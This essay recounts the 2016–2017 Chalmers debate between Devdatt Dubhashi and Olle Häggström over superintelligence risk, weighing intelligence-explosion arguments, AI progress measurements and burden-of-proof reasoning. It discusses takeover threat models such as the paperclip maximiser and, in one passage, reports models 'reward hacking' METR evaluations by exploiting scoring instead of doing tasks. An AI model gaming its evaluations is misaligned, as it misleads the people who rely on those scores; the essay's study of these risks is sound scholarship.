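# Devdatt Dubhashi and Olle Häggström on the Risk of Superintelligent AI

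## The two professors and the course of their exchange

Devdatt Dubhashi and Olle Häggström are professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. In 2016 and 2017 they disagreed in public over whether machines far more intelligent than people are a danger worth working on. Dubhashi, a computer scientist, and Shalom Lappin, a computational linguist at the University of Gothenburg, called such machines a remote possibility and pointed to job losses as the real threat from AI. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, answered that they had given no good reason for thinking the possibility remote. The exchange lasted about thirteen months and took place at a seminar, in a magazine article, on Facebook, and in a blog post and a short conference paper.

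### The idea in dispute

Both sides meant roughly the same thing by superintelligence: a machine whose general intelligence vastly exceeds that of humans. Häggström, in his blog post *Vulgopopperianism* (February 2017), counted prediction, planning and optimisation across different domains as parts of general intelligence. A chess program that can beat every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Those who worry about superintelligence think it could be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

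The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers' slides, *Artificial intelligence and superintelligence*, reproduce the passage, along with Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but according to the slides, he later suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

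The technological singularity is the supposed point at which AI passes human general intelligence and an intelligence explosion follows. In *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*, Dubhashi (2017) credited the argument to Good and its later popularity to Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. In his summary, AI systems improve exponentially, so they eventually reach human level, at which point the explosion starts. Exponential improvement is an addition to Good's argument, which requires only one machine that is good enough at designing machines, however slowly or irregularly engineers arrive at it. Dubhashi also described what he called the economic singularity, in which AI automates a large share of jobs, perhaps eventually all of them.

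By 2016 the best-known book on the subject was *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine might have goals that did not match human values, and that advanced AI is therefore a potential existential risk. In a review essay, Goertzel (2015) interpreted Bostrom as also wanting AI development heavily regulated and perhaps confined to a small set of government-approved researchers.

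Häggström ended his 2014 review of Bostrom's book by suggesting that it might prove the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (the 1962 book on pesticides) "or ever". When a Swedish translation came out in August 2017, he repeated the line in *Bostroms bok nu på svenska* ("Bostrom's book now in Swedish"; Häggström, 2017) and stood by his view that the book is important.

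### Three scholars in Gothenburg

Dubhashi is a computer scientist whose staff page at Chalmers lists 70 publications. The early ones are mostly about algorithms, especially randomised algorithms and distributed ones, where many computers in a network solve a problem together. From the early 2010s, more of them are about machine learning, including work on classifying graphs, summarising texts and discovering the different senses of a word. Later papers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to study how languages develop colour words and numerals. He was therefore a working machine-learning researcher when he wrote about superintelligence, and he thought the opinions of active AI researchers should count for more than those of armchair philosophers. He still works in the field, with Swedish Research Council funding for a project on learning abstractions for mathematics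 that runs from 2026 to 2030.

Lappin was a professor in the University of Gothenburg's department of philosophy, linguistics and theory of science. He shared the seminar and the magazine article with Dubhashi. The conference paper replying to Häggström lists only Dubhashi as its author, although he writes "we" throughout. It does not show whether Lappin agreed with the reply.

Häggström has spent most of his career on probability theory. The publication list on the University of Gothenburg's *Olle Häggström* page has many papers on percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks, and others on climate sensitivity and the use and misuse of statistical significance. His record in AI is modest next to Dubhashi's, but he was not a complete outsider. He had been writing about AI for some years before the dispute. In 2013 he published an article in a Swedish economics journal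 on the economic consequences of an intelligence explosion, and in 2014 a popular piece on what happens when computers become smarter than people. He also co-authored two technical papers on artificial reasoning, one of them presented at a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence.

*Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity* (Oxford University Press, 2016) drew Häggström into the dispute. Superintelligence is one of the book's several subjects. One section collects evidence that superintelligent machines may be within reach, and two sections of a chapter on the nature of science discuss Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the test of a scientific theory. Both parts came up again when Häggström defended himself.

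Dubhashi and Häggström had collaborated before their bad-tempered exchange in 2017. Between 2003 and 2008 they wrote five papers together, four on wireless networks and the last on a problem in probability.

### From the seminar to the summit

In May 2016, after Häggström's book had come out, Dubhashi and Lappin gave a joint seminar in Gothenburg titled "AI dangers: imagined and real". Häggström reports that he was somewhat surprised when they spent large parts of it attacking his book and Bostrom's. He says they were annoyed by the suggestion that superintelligent machines might arrive within a century or so, and that they regarded worry about an AI apocalypse as a useless distraction. His description of how they argued deserves some caution, because he was one of the seminar's two targets and wrote his account nine months later. The gist is easier to trust, because Dubhashi and Lappin soon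 published much the same argument.

They did so in February 2017, in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society for computer scientists. *AI Dangers* (Dubhashi and Lappin, 2017) fills three pages of the magazine's opinion section and keeps the seminar's title. Häggström found its content related to the seminar's "although not quite identical". The article is the fullest statement of their case that superintelligence is no near-term concern. They introduced the two books they were criticizing as the work of "a mathematician" and "a philosopher", and named Häggström once in the running text. The reference number after "a mathematician" leads to the wrong book, one by John Markoff about humans and robots, and the reference list misspells Häggström's name. Readers new to the dispute could therefore have had some trouble identifying whom the article was criticizing.

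The same winter, Dubhashi, Häggström and a few others discussed the matter on Facebook. Häggström had meant to write a reply since the seminar but kept putting it off. He says Dubhashi's remarks there finally made him do it, and *Vulgopopperianism* appeared the following week. In it he accuses Dubhashi and Lappin of placing nearly the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis they disliked.

Häggström expected Dubhashi to answer in the comments under the post, but Dubhashi answered at length on Facebook, in what Häggström called a "somewhat Trumpian" rant. Häggström quoted a single sentence from this reply to illustrate how poor he found its arguments, which gives readers little basis for judging what Dubhashi said there. The earlier Facebook remarks are also available as extracts selected by an opponent. They are a weaker guide to Dubhashi's considered position than the article and the conference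 paper, where he chose the words and the context himself.

In the comment section, a reader called ctail took the computer scientists' side and offered to explain what Dubhashi had meant. That conversation went better after a bad start. Häggström apologised for one grumpy answer and wrote that he wanted to understand the view that superintelligence is silly, but had not yet managed to.

Dubhashi's formal reply came out on 9 June 2017 in the proceedings of the summit of the International Society for the Study of Information (IS4SI), which ran on his own campus, Chalmers, from 12 to 16 June. *Introduction to the Proceedings of the is4si-2017 Summit* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2017), written by the summit's chair, describes a large and loosely organised event with four conferences, four symposia, four workshops and fourteen expert panels. The proceedings place Dubhashi's paper in a symposium on cognitive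 distributed computing. The paper is only a few pages long and covers both singularities, but it quotes Häggström's post directly and responds to it. Dubhashi had the opportunity there to dispute Häggström's account of the seminar and did not, though the omission means little in so short a paper.

Häggström had a more prominent platform, a keynote lecture on 15 June, according to IS4SI's *Keynote Speakers*. In his abstract, *Should apocalyptic AI scenarios be taken seriously?* (Häggström 2017), he asks whether humans can count on staying in control once they are no longer the most intelligent creatures on the planet. He credits the worry to Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, and promises a "cool-headed and balanced evaluation". He also mentions people who regard such concerns as a useless or even dangerous distraction. He doesn't name them, but four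 months earlier he had summed up Dubhashi and Lappin's view as a "useless distraction".

Both men were thus on the programme of the same meeting and thinking about the same question, but there is no evidence that they discussed it publicly there. IS4SI's *Gothenburg Summit in Pictures and in Words* (2017) lists the members of ten of the fourteen panels, or eleven if two nearly identical entries count separately, and none of these included both men. Häggström sat on a panel about the good information society, while Dubhashi appears only among the highlights of the conferences, symposia and workshops.

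The most likely place for an encounter was a panel on the future of work, since jobs were Dubhashi's main concern. In *The Future of Work*, the panel's moderator, Dahlbom (2017), started from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's Oxford study of automation, which Dubhashi also cited in his paper. Dahlbom made the whole audience the panel instead of appointing panellists, and collected its views electronically under the name "crowdbate". Dubhashi and Häggström may each have taken part from the audience.

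No staged debate between Dubhashi and Häggström is on record. The closest they came was the May 2016 seminar, where Dubhashi and Lappin were the speakers.

In the second half of 2017, Häggström turned to other opponents on his blog. He argued against the psychologist Steven Pinker, the science writer Michael Shermer and the AI researcher Yann LeCun on the same question, without mentioning Dubhashi or Lappin. In October, after a panel with Pinker at the European Parliament, he anticipated readers asking how the prediction of a future superintelligence could ever be falsified, and referred them to the argument he had made against Dubhashi and Lappin in *Vulgopopperianism*. That autumn he ran a two-month guest programme on existential risk at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg. Dubhashi published two more opinion pieces in *Communications of the ACM*, "AI futures" in 2021 and "Can Universities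 Combat the 'Wrong Kind of AI'?" in 2022.

### Common ground

Despite the irritation, the two sides started from similar premises. Häggström got the impression from the seminar that nobody involved believed in a "mysterious divine spark" behind human intelligence. As he understood them, they agreed that intelligence arises from physical processes, and that evolution, in producing the human brain, cannot plausibly have come anywhere near the highest intelligence possible. If both things are true, some arrangement of matter would be vastly more intelligent than a human, and superintelligence is possible in principle. Häggström added in a footnote that his argument does not really depend on this agreement.

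Dubhashi was more guarded in print. He and Lappin wrote that there is "no logical inconsistency" in supposing that superintelligent agents will appear. This concedes less than Häggström's version, because physics can rule out something that involves no logical contradiction, such as a perpetual motion machine. The conference paper goes further, as Dubhashi considers arguments that some fundamental logical or technological limit prevents superintelligence, including arguments from computational complexity theory, and says that he does not find them convincing. This is close to the position Häggström ascribed to him, so Häggström's report of the seminar seems fair on this point.

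None of this settles whether engineers can find the right arrangement of matter, or how long they would need. Häggström thought the real question was whether human technology can produce it within a century or so, and in his post he set the deadline at 2100. Dubhashi quoted that formulation in his reply and objected that it was too vague for anyone to assign it a probability.

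## Dubhashi and Lappin's case against near-term superintelligence

In a February 2017 article, Dubhashi and Lappin gave five technical reasons to doubt that anyone would build a superintelligent machine soon. These concerned computer hardware, the way AI systems then learned, the absence of self-improving programs, the difficulty of copying a brain, and the immaturity of the method that best fits Bostrom's most famous example. Almost ten years of AI research since then make it possible to check most of these reasons.

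### Hardware

Dubhashi and Lappin began with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who treats superintelligence as the inevitable result of progress in computing. Kurzweil expects AI to grow in the way described by Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, until it reaches the singularity. They objected that Moore's Law describes hardware, and that progress in hardware is a poor analogy for progress in AI. They added that the doubling has to end because chips will reach physical limits.

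Both objections still hold. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times. Hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, the objections damage only Kurzweil's version of the argument, because Good does not mention Moore's Law and its end would not affect his version.

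Hardware also matters more than the objection suggests. Dubhashi and Lappin credited the recent advances in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) to faster processors and larger data sets. Researchers have since measured this connection in "scaling laws", which relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These are power laws, so each further cut in error requires multiplying the inputs. Thorstad reasonably takes this as a sign of slow returns, but the laws also provide a measured link between computing power and performance, which Kurzweil's analogy lacked.

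### Labelled data and narrow skills

In 2017 Dubhashi and Lappin pointed out that almost all the recent advances in AI depended on supervised learning, although most of the world's data has no labels. In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs that people have marked to show which ones contain cats. The advances also came in narrow tasks such as image recognition, not in general learning that requires complex reasoning. Dubhashi and Lappin considered the jump from there to superintelligence "more than fanciful".

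This was an accurate description of the field, and leading deep-learning researchers said much the same. But it soon became outdated, because developers found a way to train on unlabelled text. In self-supervised learning, a language model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The passage already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. If the model gives the actual next token a probability p, its error, or loss, is −ln p. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss over an enormous quantity of text.

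Predicting text well takes many skills, though it may sound like another narrow task. It is hard to predict the last line of a worked sum without doing the sum, or the next line of a computer program without some grasp of what the program is for. After this training, developers train the model further on human examples and ratings, and on problems with checkable answers. Labels are still useful, but a shortage of them no longer holds the field back as it did in 2017.

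AI systems later began to do complex reasoning. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A year later the contest's graders gave a DeepMind language model a gold-medal score for solving five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language.

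The skills are still uneven. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Systems like these are too broad to call "narrow", but they are not yet reliable across an entire ordinary office job.

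### Self-improvement

Dubhashi and Lappin also observed that no existing algorithm improved itself in the loop Good had imagined. They wrote that AI progress was not exponential "in any meaningful sense" but came in irregular spurts that often surprised people. Dubhashi was blunter on Facebook, where he wrote that simplistic arguments about self-improving AI betray "a total lack of understanding of where AI currently is".

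Häggström repeated the phrase in his reply, a comment under the blog post. He wrote that such arguments "are not about what is happening right now" but about what might happen after an AI breakthrough, possibly in the distant future. The reader ctail then asked what bearing recent AI progress could have on superintelligence in that case, and said that current methods contained no mechanism from which one could reasonably expect it to develop. ctail recommended an essay by the physicist David Deutsch. Häggström took Deutsch to be arguing that true creativity involves something nobody yet understands or knows how to formalise, and found this argument respectable but not persuasive.

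Häggström is right about the logic. Good claimed that if a machine becomes good enough at designing machines, an intelligence explosion follows. The fact that no such machine exists does not refute this conditional. It does bear on how soon the condition might be met, and on that question Dubhashi and Lappin had a reasonable point in 2017. Rejecting the conditional itself requires showing that self-improvement would stall.

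Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that they would then improve explosively. He argues mainly against Bostrom, who defines the rate of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement takes.

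Suppose the effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence, I, because the machine does the work. With constant recalcitrance, dI/dt = kI, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter, then dI/dt = kI². The solution is hyperbolic growth, I(t) = I₀/(1 − kI₀t), which becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(kI₀). In Bostrom's version, where human designers keep contributing, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

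Thorstad replies that recalcitrance normally rises, because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's Law is itself an example. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept the doubling going by adding more people and money, whereas Bostrom had treated the doubling as the product of roughly constant effort.

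Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and energy, which nobody can expand a thousandfold overnight. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad adds that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.

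Thorstad finds little support in the literature for the claim that returns would hold up over many rounds of self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and gave the example of Alan Turing, whose greater intelligence than the average person's led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one episode from the very beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out, cannot show that returns would last.

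Thorstad's argument is stronger than anything in the 2017 article, but it is mostly about speed. He calculates that if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. That rate would still be more than fast enough for Häggström's hypothesis that superintelligence is within reach by 2100. If intelligence can be measured on such a scale at all, a thousandfold increase between 2017 and 2100 needs growth of only about 9 percent a year. A reader could therefore accept Thorstad's whole argument and still agree with Häggström on the date. In *Thinking in advance about the last algorithm we ever need to invent* (2018), Häggström listed both when superintelligence might emerge and how suddenly as key issues.

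### The pace since 2017

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model should succeed 50 percent of the time. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

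In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days across all the models it had measured and 130.8 days for models since 2023. In May, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

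These figures count heavily against the 2017 description of progress as irregular and in no meaningful sense exponential. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The figures also weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. He had invited believers in the singularity to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. Time horizon is a candidate, though the length of a task is not the same as the intelligence it requires.

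There are good reasons to interpret the curve cautiously. METR's tasks are mostly in software and are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of the trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The models' judgement is also weak. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Within a year, however, newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks.

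Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so weakness there could slow a self-improvement loop, but a partial loop now seems to exist. A METR team spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic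 in October 2026* (2026).

People still direct this research, so it falls short of Good's machine, which designs its successor by itself. It is unclear whether the loop will strengthen as people leave it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages: better models supply more research labour, this labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. He rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks because extra labour has already doubled the pace without a matching acceleration in computing power. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and that the evidence on an intelligence explosion "still could go either way".

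Others are more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The forecast may be wrong. But although Dubhashi and Lappin were right when they observed that AI systems did not work in Good's self-improvement loop, by late 2026 this was true only of the complete loop, with no people in it.

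### Copying a brain

Kurzweil's other route to superintelligence is to scan a human brain, copy its structure into a computer and run the copy on faster hardware. Dubhashi and Lappin answered that even a complete wiring diagram of the brain would not show engineers how to reproduce human thought. Their example was the nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons. They wrote that its wiring was mapped in 2006 (biologists had published a nearly complete map in 1986) and that the map had led to little real understanding of the worm's brain. They also mentioned the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European programme that many leading neuroscientists revolted against.

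Häggström complained that at the seminar, the pair had dismissed the whole proposal after merely mentioning one potential complication. The article offers more than one, so the complaint applies better to the seminar. Together, the worm and the revolt show that brain emulation is hard and that a map alone is not enough, but not that emulation will still be out of reach in 2100.

Dorkenwald and colleagues have since mapped a fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from that wiring in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). When they switched on the simulated taste neurons, the simulation predicted which other neurons help start feeding, and experiments on living flies supported the predictions. Researchers can therefore learn more from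 a map than the worm's example suggests. But the claim that a map is not enough still stands, because a human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a model of one feeding circuit is far simpler than a mind.

Dubhashi and Lappin remarked in the same article that AI engineers rarely imitate the brain, just as aircraft designers build jets rather than machines that fly like birds. The models that now prove theorems did not come from brain scans. If Dubhashi and Lappin are right, the difficulty of copying a brain is weak evidence against superintelligence by other means.

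### The paperclip machine

The last argument concerns a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous, in which a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As it gets better at this, it eventually sets itself sub-goals that help with the main one, such as obtaining more raw material. If it becomes intelligent enough, it might turn every available resource into paperclips, including people. It would do this without malice, because its designers gave it a harmless-looking goal and failed to foresee what a very capable machine would do to achieve it.

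Dubhashi and Lappin thought reinforcement learning was the existing technology that best fit this story, with the number of paperclips as the reward. Google DeepMind had combined the method with deep learning to play Atari video games and to beat a world champion at Go. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that it was still in "a thoroughly primitive state" for more complex tasks, a view they also attributed to DeepMind's own scientists. They thought Bostrom and Häggström had written about the danger with little regard for the actual technology.

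Dubhashi and Lappin's assessment was reasonable in 2017, but it concerns when a superintelligent machine might exist. The paperclip thought experiment is about what such a machine would do with a badly chosen goal, and better knowledge of 2017's algorithms would not have changed that. Reinforcement learning is also no longer primitive and has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, Newsroom America reports, because a computer can check the answers and reward correct ones automatically. A small-scale version of the paperclip problem has come with this progress. When METR tests models, its reviewers have to look for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

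### An "exceedingly small" probability

Dubhashi and Lappin admitted that it is difficult to calculate a meaningful probability for the singularity, but concluded that the probability is "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and said that most researchers at the forefront of AI agreed. Surveys make that agreement doubtful. In a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years. Human-level AI is not superintelligence, so a researcher could hold both opinions, but would need a further reason to think the step from one to the other exceedingly unlikely.

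The strength of the case also depends on how far ahead the foreseeable future extends. If Dubhashi and Lappin meant ten years, they have been right so far, since no superintelligent machine existed by December 2026. If they meant the century or so that Häggström had in mind, most of their evidence was the wrong kind, because it described what AI systems could do in 2017, and much of it went out of date within a decade. Their points about Moore's Law and brain maps have lasted better, but they count against only two of the possible routes to superintelligence.

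## Häggström's burden-of-proof objection and Dubhashi's reply

In *Vulgopopperianism*, Häggström objected that Dubhashi and Lappin demanded proof from people who take superintelligence seriously and treated their own view as correct in the meantime. He did not challenge most of their technical reasons. Dubhashi replied in *Singularities and Cognitive Computing*.

### White swans and superintelligent machines

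The title of the post refers to a vulgar form of Karl Popper's philosophy. The two rival hypotheses in Popper's example are "all swans are white" and "at least one non-white swan exists". One black swan refutes the first and proves the second, but no number of white swans can prove the first, because the next swan might be black. It therefore seems fair to ask those who believe in black swans to produce one.

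Häggström thinks few real disputes are as lopsided as this. A vulgopopperian, in his definition, is someone who

- knows Popper's theory of science moderately well,
- is fond of the asymmetry in the swan example, and
- whenever two hypotheses compete, claims some asymmetry that puts all or almost all the burden of proof on the one he dislikes, and takes the other as correct until a conclusive proof arrives.

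He had met many such people among deniers of climate change. To show that Dubhashi and Lappin belonged with them, he set up two hypotheses:

- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard to achieve. Human technological progress will not reach it by 2100, except possibly by extreme luck.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy to achieve. It is within reach of human technology by 2100, provided that progress continues unhampered.

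A vulgopopperian who dislikes H2 can treat a superintelligent machine as the black swan, arguing that only building one would refute H1 and that H1 stands until somebody does. Häggström says Dubhashi and Lappin argued very much like this at their seminar, dismissing all the evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility".

Häggström answered by imagining another vulgopopperian, O.V., who dislikes H1 instead. O.V. says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a concrete obstacle that provably nobody can get around, such as a theorem showing that the only way to find a superintelligent design is to search blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Nobody has produced such a theorem, so O.V. concludes that H2 is overwhelmingly more plausible and that Dubhashi and Lappin have shown only the "mere logical possibility" of H1. Häggström considers O.V.'s rule just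 as arbitrary as Dubhashi and Lappin's, and thinks the reasonable course is to treat the two hypotheses symmetrically.

The swan analogy holds in one respect. A working superintelligence would prove H2 at once, whereas it is hard to imagine any single discovery that would prove H1 before 2100. But this difference concerns only what a conclusive proof would look like. It gives no reason to think H1 more probable today, as O.V. shows. The mirror image does not work, however, against an opponent who has actual evidence for H1.

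### Does the charge fit the article?

"Vulgopopperian" is a poor description of Dubhashi and Lappin's magazine article, because they offer evidence in it. They mention neither Popper nor swans, and they never say that H1 stands until somebody builds a superintelligent machine. They give technical reasons, which they would not need if they placed the whole burden of proof on the other side.

The charge has more force against the article's conclusion. Dubhashi and Lappin write that "much, if not all" of the argument for existential risk seems to rest on mere logical possibility, yet they do not explain why AI's limitations in 2017 should last. They need some presumption in favour of H1 to get from "AI cannot do this now" to "the probability is exceedingly small". Still, this gap in their argument is a milder fault than refusing to argue at all.

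Häggström was mainly writing about the seminar and a Facebook discussion in which he saw the same asymmetry. His post mentions the article only in a footnote, so he may have described the seminar correctly but been unfair to the argument in the article.

### The earlier argument with David Sumpter

Häggström had already had a similar dispute in October 2013, when the mathematician David Sumpter argued in a guest post on Häggström's blog that talk of an intelligence explosion is nonsense. In *No nonsense*, Häggström (2013) took Sumpter to be claiming that the subject is unscientific and that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely. He rejected both claims but described himself as agnostic on whether one is likely.

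Sumpter's test for science was that researchers build models, make predictions, compare them with data and revise the models. Häggström accepted the test, and he accepted that nobody in 2013 could directly test a statement such as "an intelligence explosion is likely to happen around 2100". But nobody can directly test a forecast of the distant future climate either. Climate scientists deduce such forecasts, through models, from things they can observe, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the way water vapour amplifies warming. Häggström argued that a forecast about AI can likewise rest on testable parts, such as the growth in hardware performance, the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once, and what psychologists know about biases in human thinking.

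Sumpter had compared an intelligence explosion with the much humbler goal of building a person-sized robot that can walk for two minutes in a light wind without falling over. Häggström agreed that the explosion is many times harder to achieve, but denied that this makes it many times less probable. His example was Gothenburg's half marathon, which he had started 16 times and finished every time. Finishing is far harder than running the first 500 metres, yet he put his chances at about 0.97 for the whole race and 0.995 for the first 500 metres.

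Sumpter replied in the comments that existing data could not support a discussion of an intelligence explosion, and that he had never meant to call one unlikely. He said he could predict Häggström's race because he had a model that many runners had already tested. For an intelligence explosion, he could think of many plausible models, only some of which predicted one, and he had no data for choosing among them. He added that Charles Darwin spent five years sailing round the world and collecting observations before he sketched his theory.

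Häggström won the narrower argument, because a forecast can be scientific before anyone can test it directly. His comparison with climate science gives less support to any particular forecast about AI. Climate scientists know much of the physics that connects the parts of their models, whereas nobody had a comparable theory of how faster chips and better algorithms would produce general intelligence. Häggström conceded that climate science stood on "incomparably firmer ground". When Sumpter told him it was up to him to produce the data, he answered "Fair enough". He said he had data to inform a model but none that conclusively showed an intelligence explosion to be possible and likely, so he called the question open.

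Another reader argued that since nobody had shown an intelligence explosion to be possible, there was no reason to believe in it. Häggström replied that there is a huge jump from "X has not been established" to "there is no reason to take the possibility of X seriously". He made the same objection to Dubhashi and Lappin more than three years later, this time using swans as an example.

### Are the hypotheses too vague for probabilities?

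Dubhashi opened his 2017 reply by agreeing that H1 and H2 are symmetrical, "but not in the way Häggström suggests". He took Häggström to mean that one can give each hypothesis a 50 percent prior (the probability assigned before looking at the evidence). According to Dubhashi, the two are symmetrical only in that both are too vague for anyone to assign them a meaningful probability.

The post contains no such 50 percent. Häggström asked for a symmetric burden of proof, which is a rule about how to treat evidence, and it works with any prior. Bayes' rule shows the difference. In terms of odds, it is

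odds of H2 after the evidence = odds of H2 before × P(evidence if H2 is true) / P(evidence if H1 is true).

Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic gives H2 a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If she then learns something that is five times as likely under H2 as under H1, her odds become 5 to 9 and her probability for H2 rises to about 36 percent. If the evidence were instead five times as likely under H1, her odds would become 1 to 45 and her probability would fall to about 2 percent. She treats the hypotheses symmetrically even though she started far from 50 percent. A vulgopopperian who also started at 10 percent would dismiss everything short of a finished superintelligence, so he would stay at 10 percent until somebody built one.

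Häggström's wording made the misreading somewhat easier. He wrote that it is "not a priori obvious" which hypothesis is more plausible. Not knowing which is more plausible is different from judging them equally plausible, but a quick reader could miss the difference. In the comments he said he had no strong opinion on which was true. In the Sumpter exchange he had called the probability of an intelligence explosion "a deep and difficult problem", and added in a footnote that a probability can be hard to estimate without being small.

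The complaint about vagueness is fairer. H1 and H2 do not specify how far a machine must surpass people to count as superintelligent, or how much luck is extreme. "Within reach" is also vague, since H2 could be true even if nobody ever built the machine. Häggström admitted to "some vagueness or lack of precision" and asked readers to ignore it for the sake of the discussion. But vagueness usually makes a probability rough, not meaningless. People can sensibly say that next summer will probably be warm without agreeing on exactly what temperature counts as warm.

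Forecasters can also reduce the vagueness. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a system would count as existing if most of the survey's panel agreed that it did. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. AGI in this sense is well short of superintelligence, but the forecast has the same deadline as H2 and fairly precise terms.

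Dubhashi's objection is also a problem for his own February article with Lappin, in which they called the probability of the singularity "exceedingly small". If H2 is too vague to have a meaningful probability, it is hard to see how the singularity could have an exceedingly small one. He might answer that they meant only the foreseeable future, which ends well before 2100, or that "exceedingly small" was a rough judgement and not a number. But the first answer would not count against H2, and the second would allow Häggström to make rough judgements too. Dubhashi did not repeat the phrase in June, when he called the singularity "only a very distant logical possibility".

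### Gut feelings and who has them

Bostrom and Häggström had cited surveys of expert opinion. Dubhashi dismissed the answers as "gutestimates", gut feelings from people who had no meaningful evidence. He also complained that the surveys did not separate AI researchers, whose opinions he trusted more, from philosophers.

This last point is wrong about the best-known survey of the time, which Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, partly for use in *Superintelligence*. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the answers of four groups separately. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

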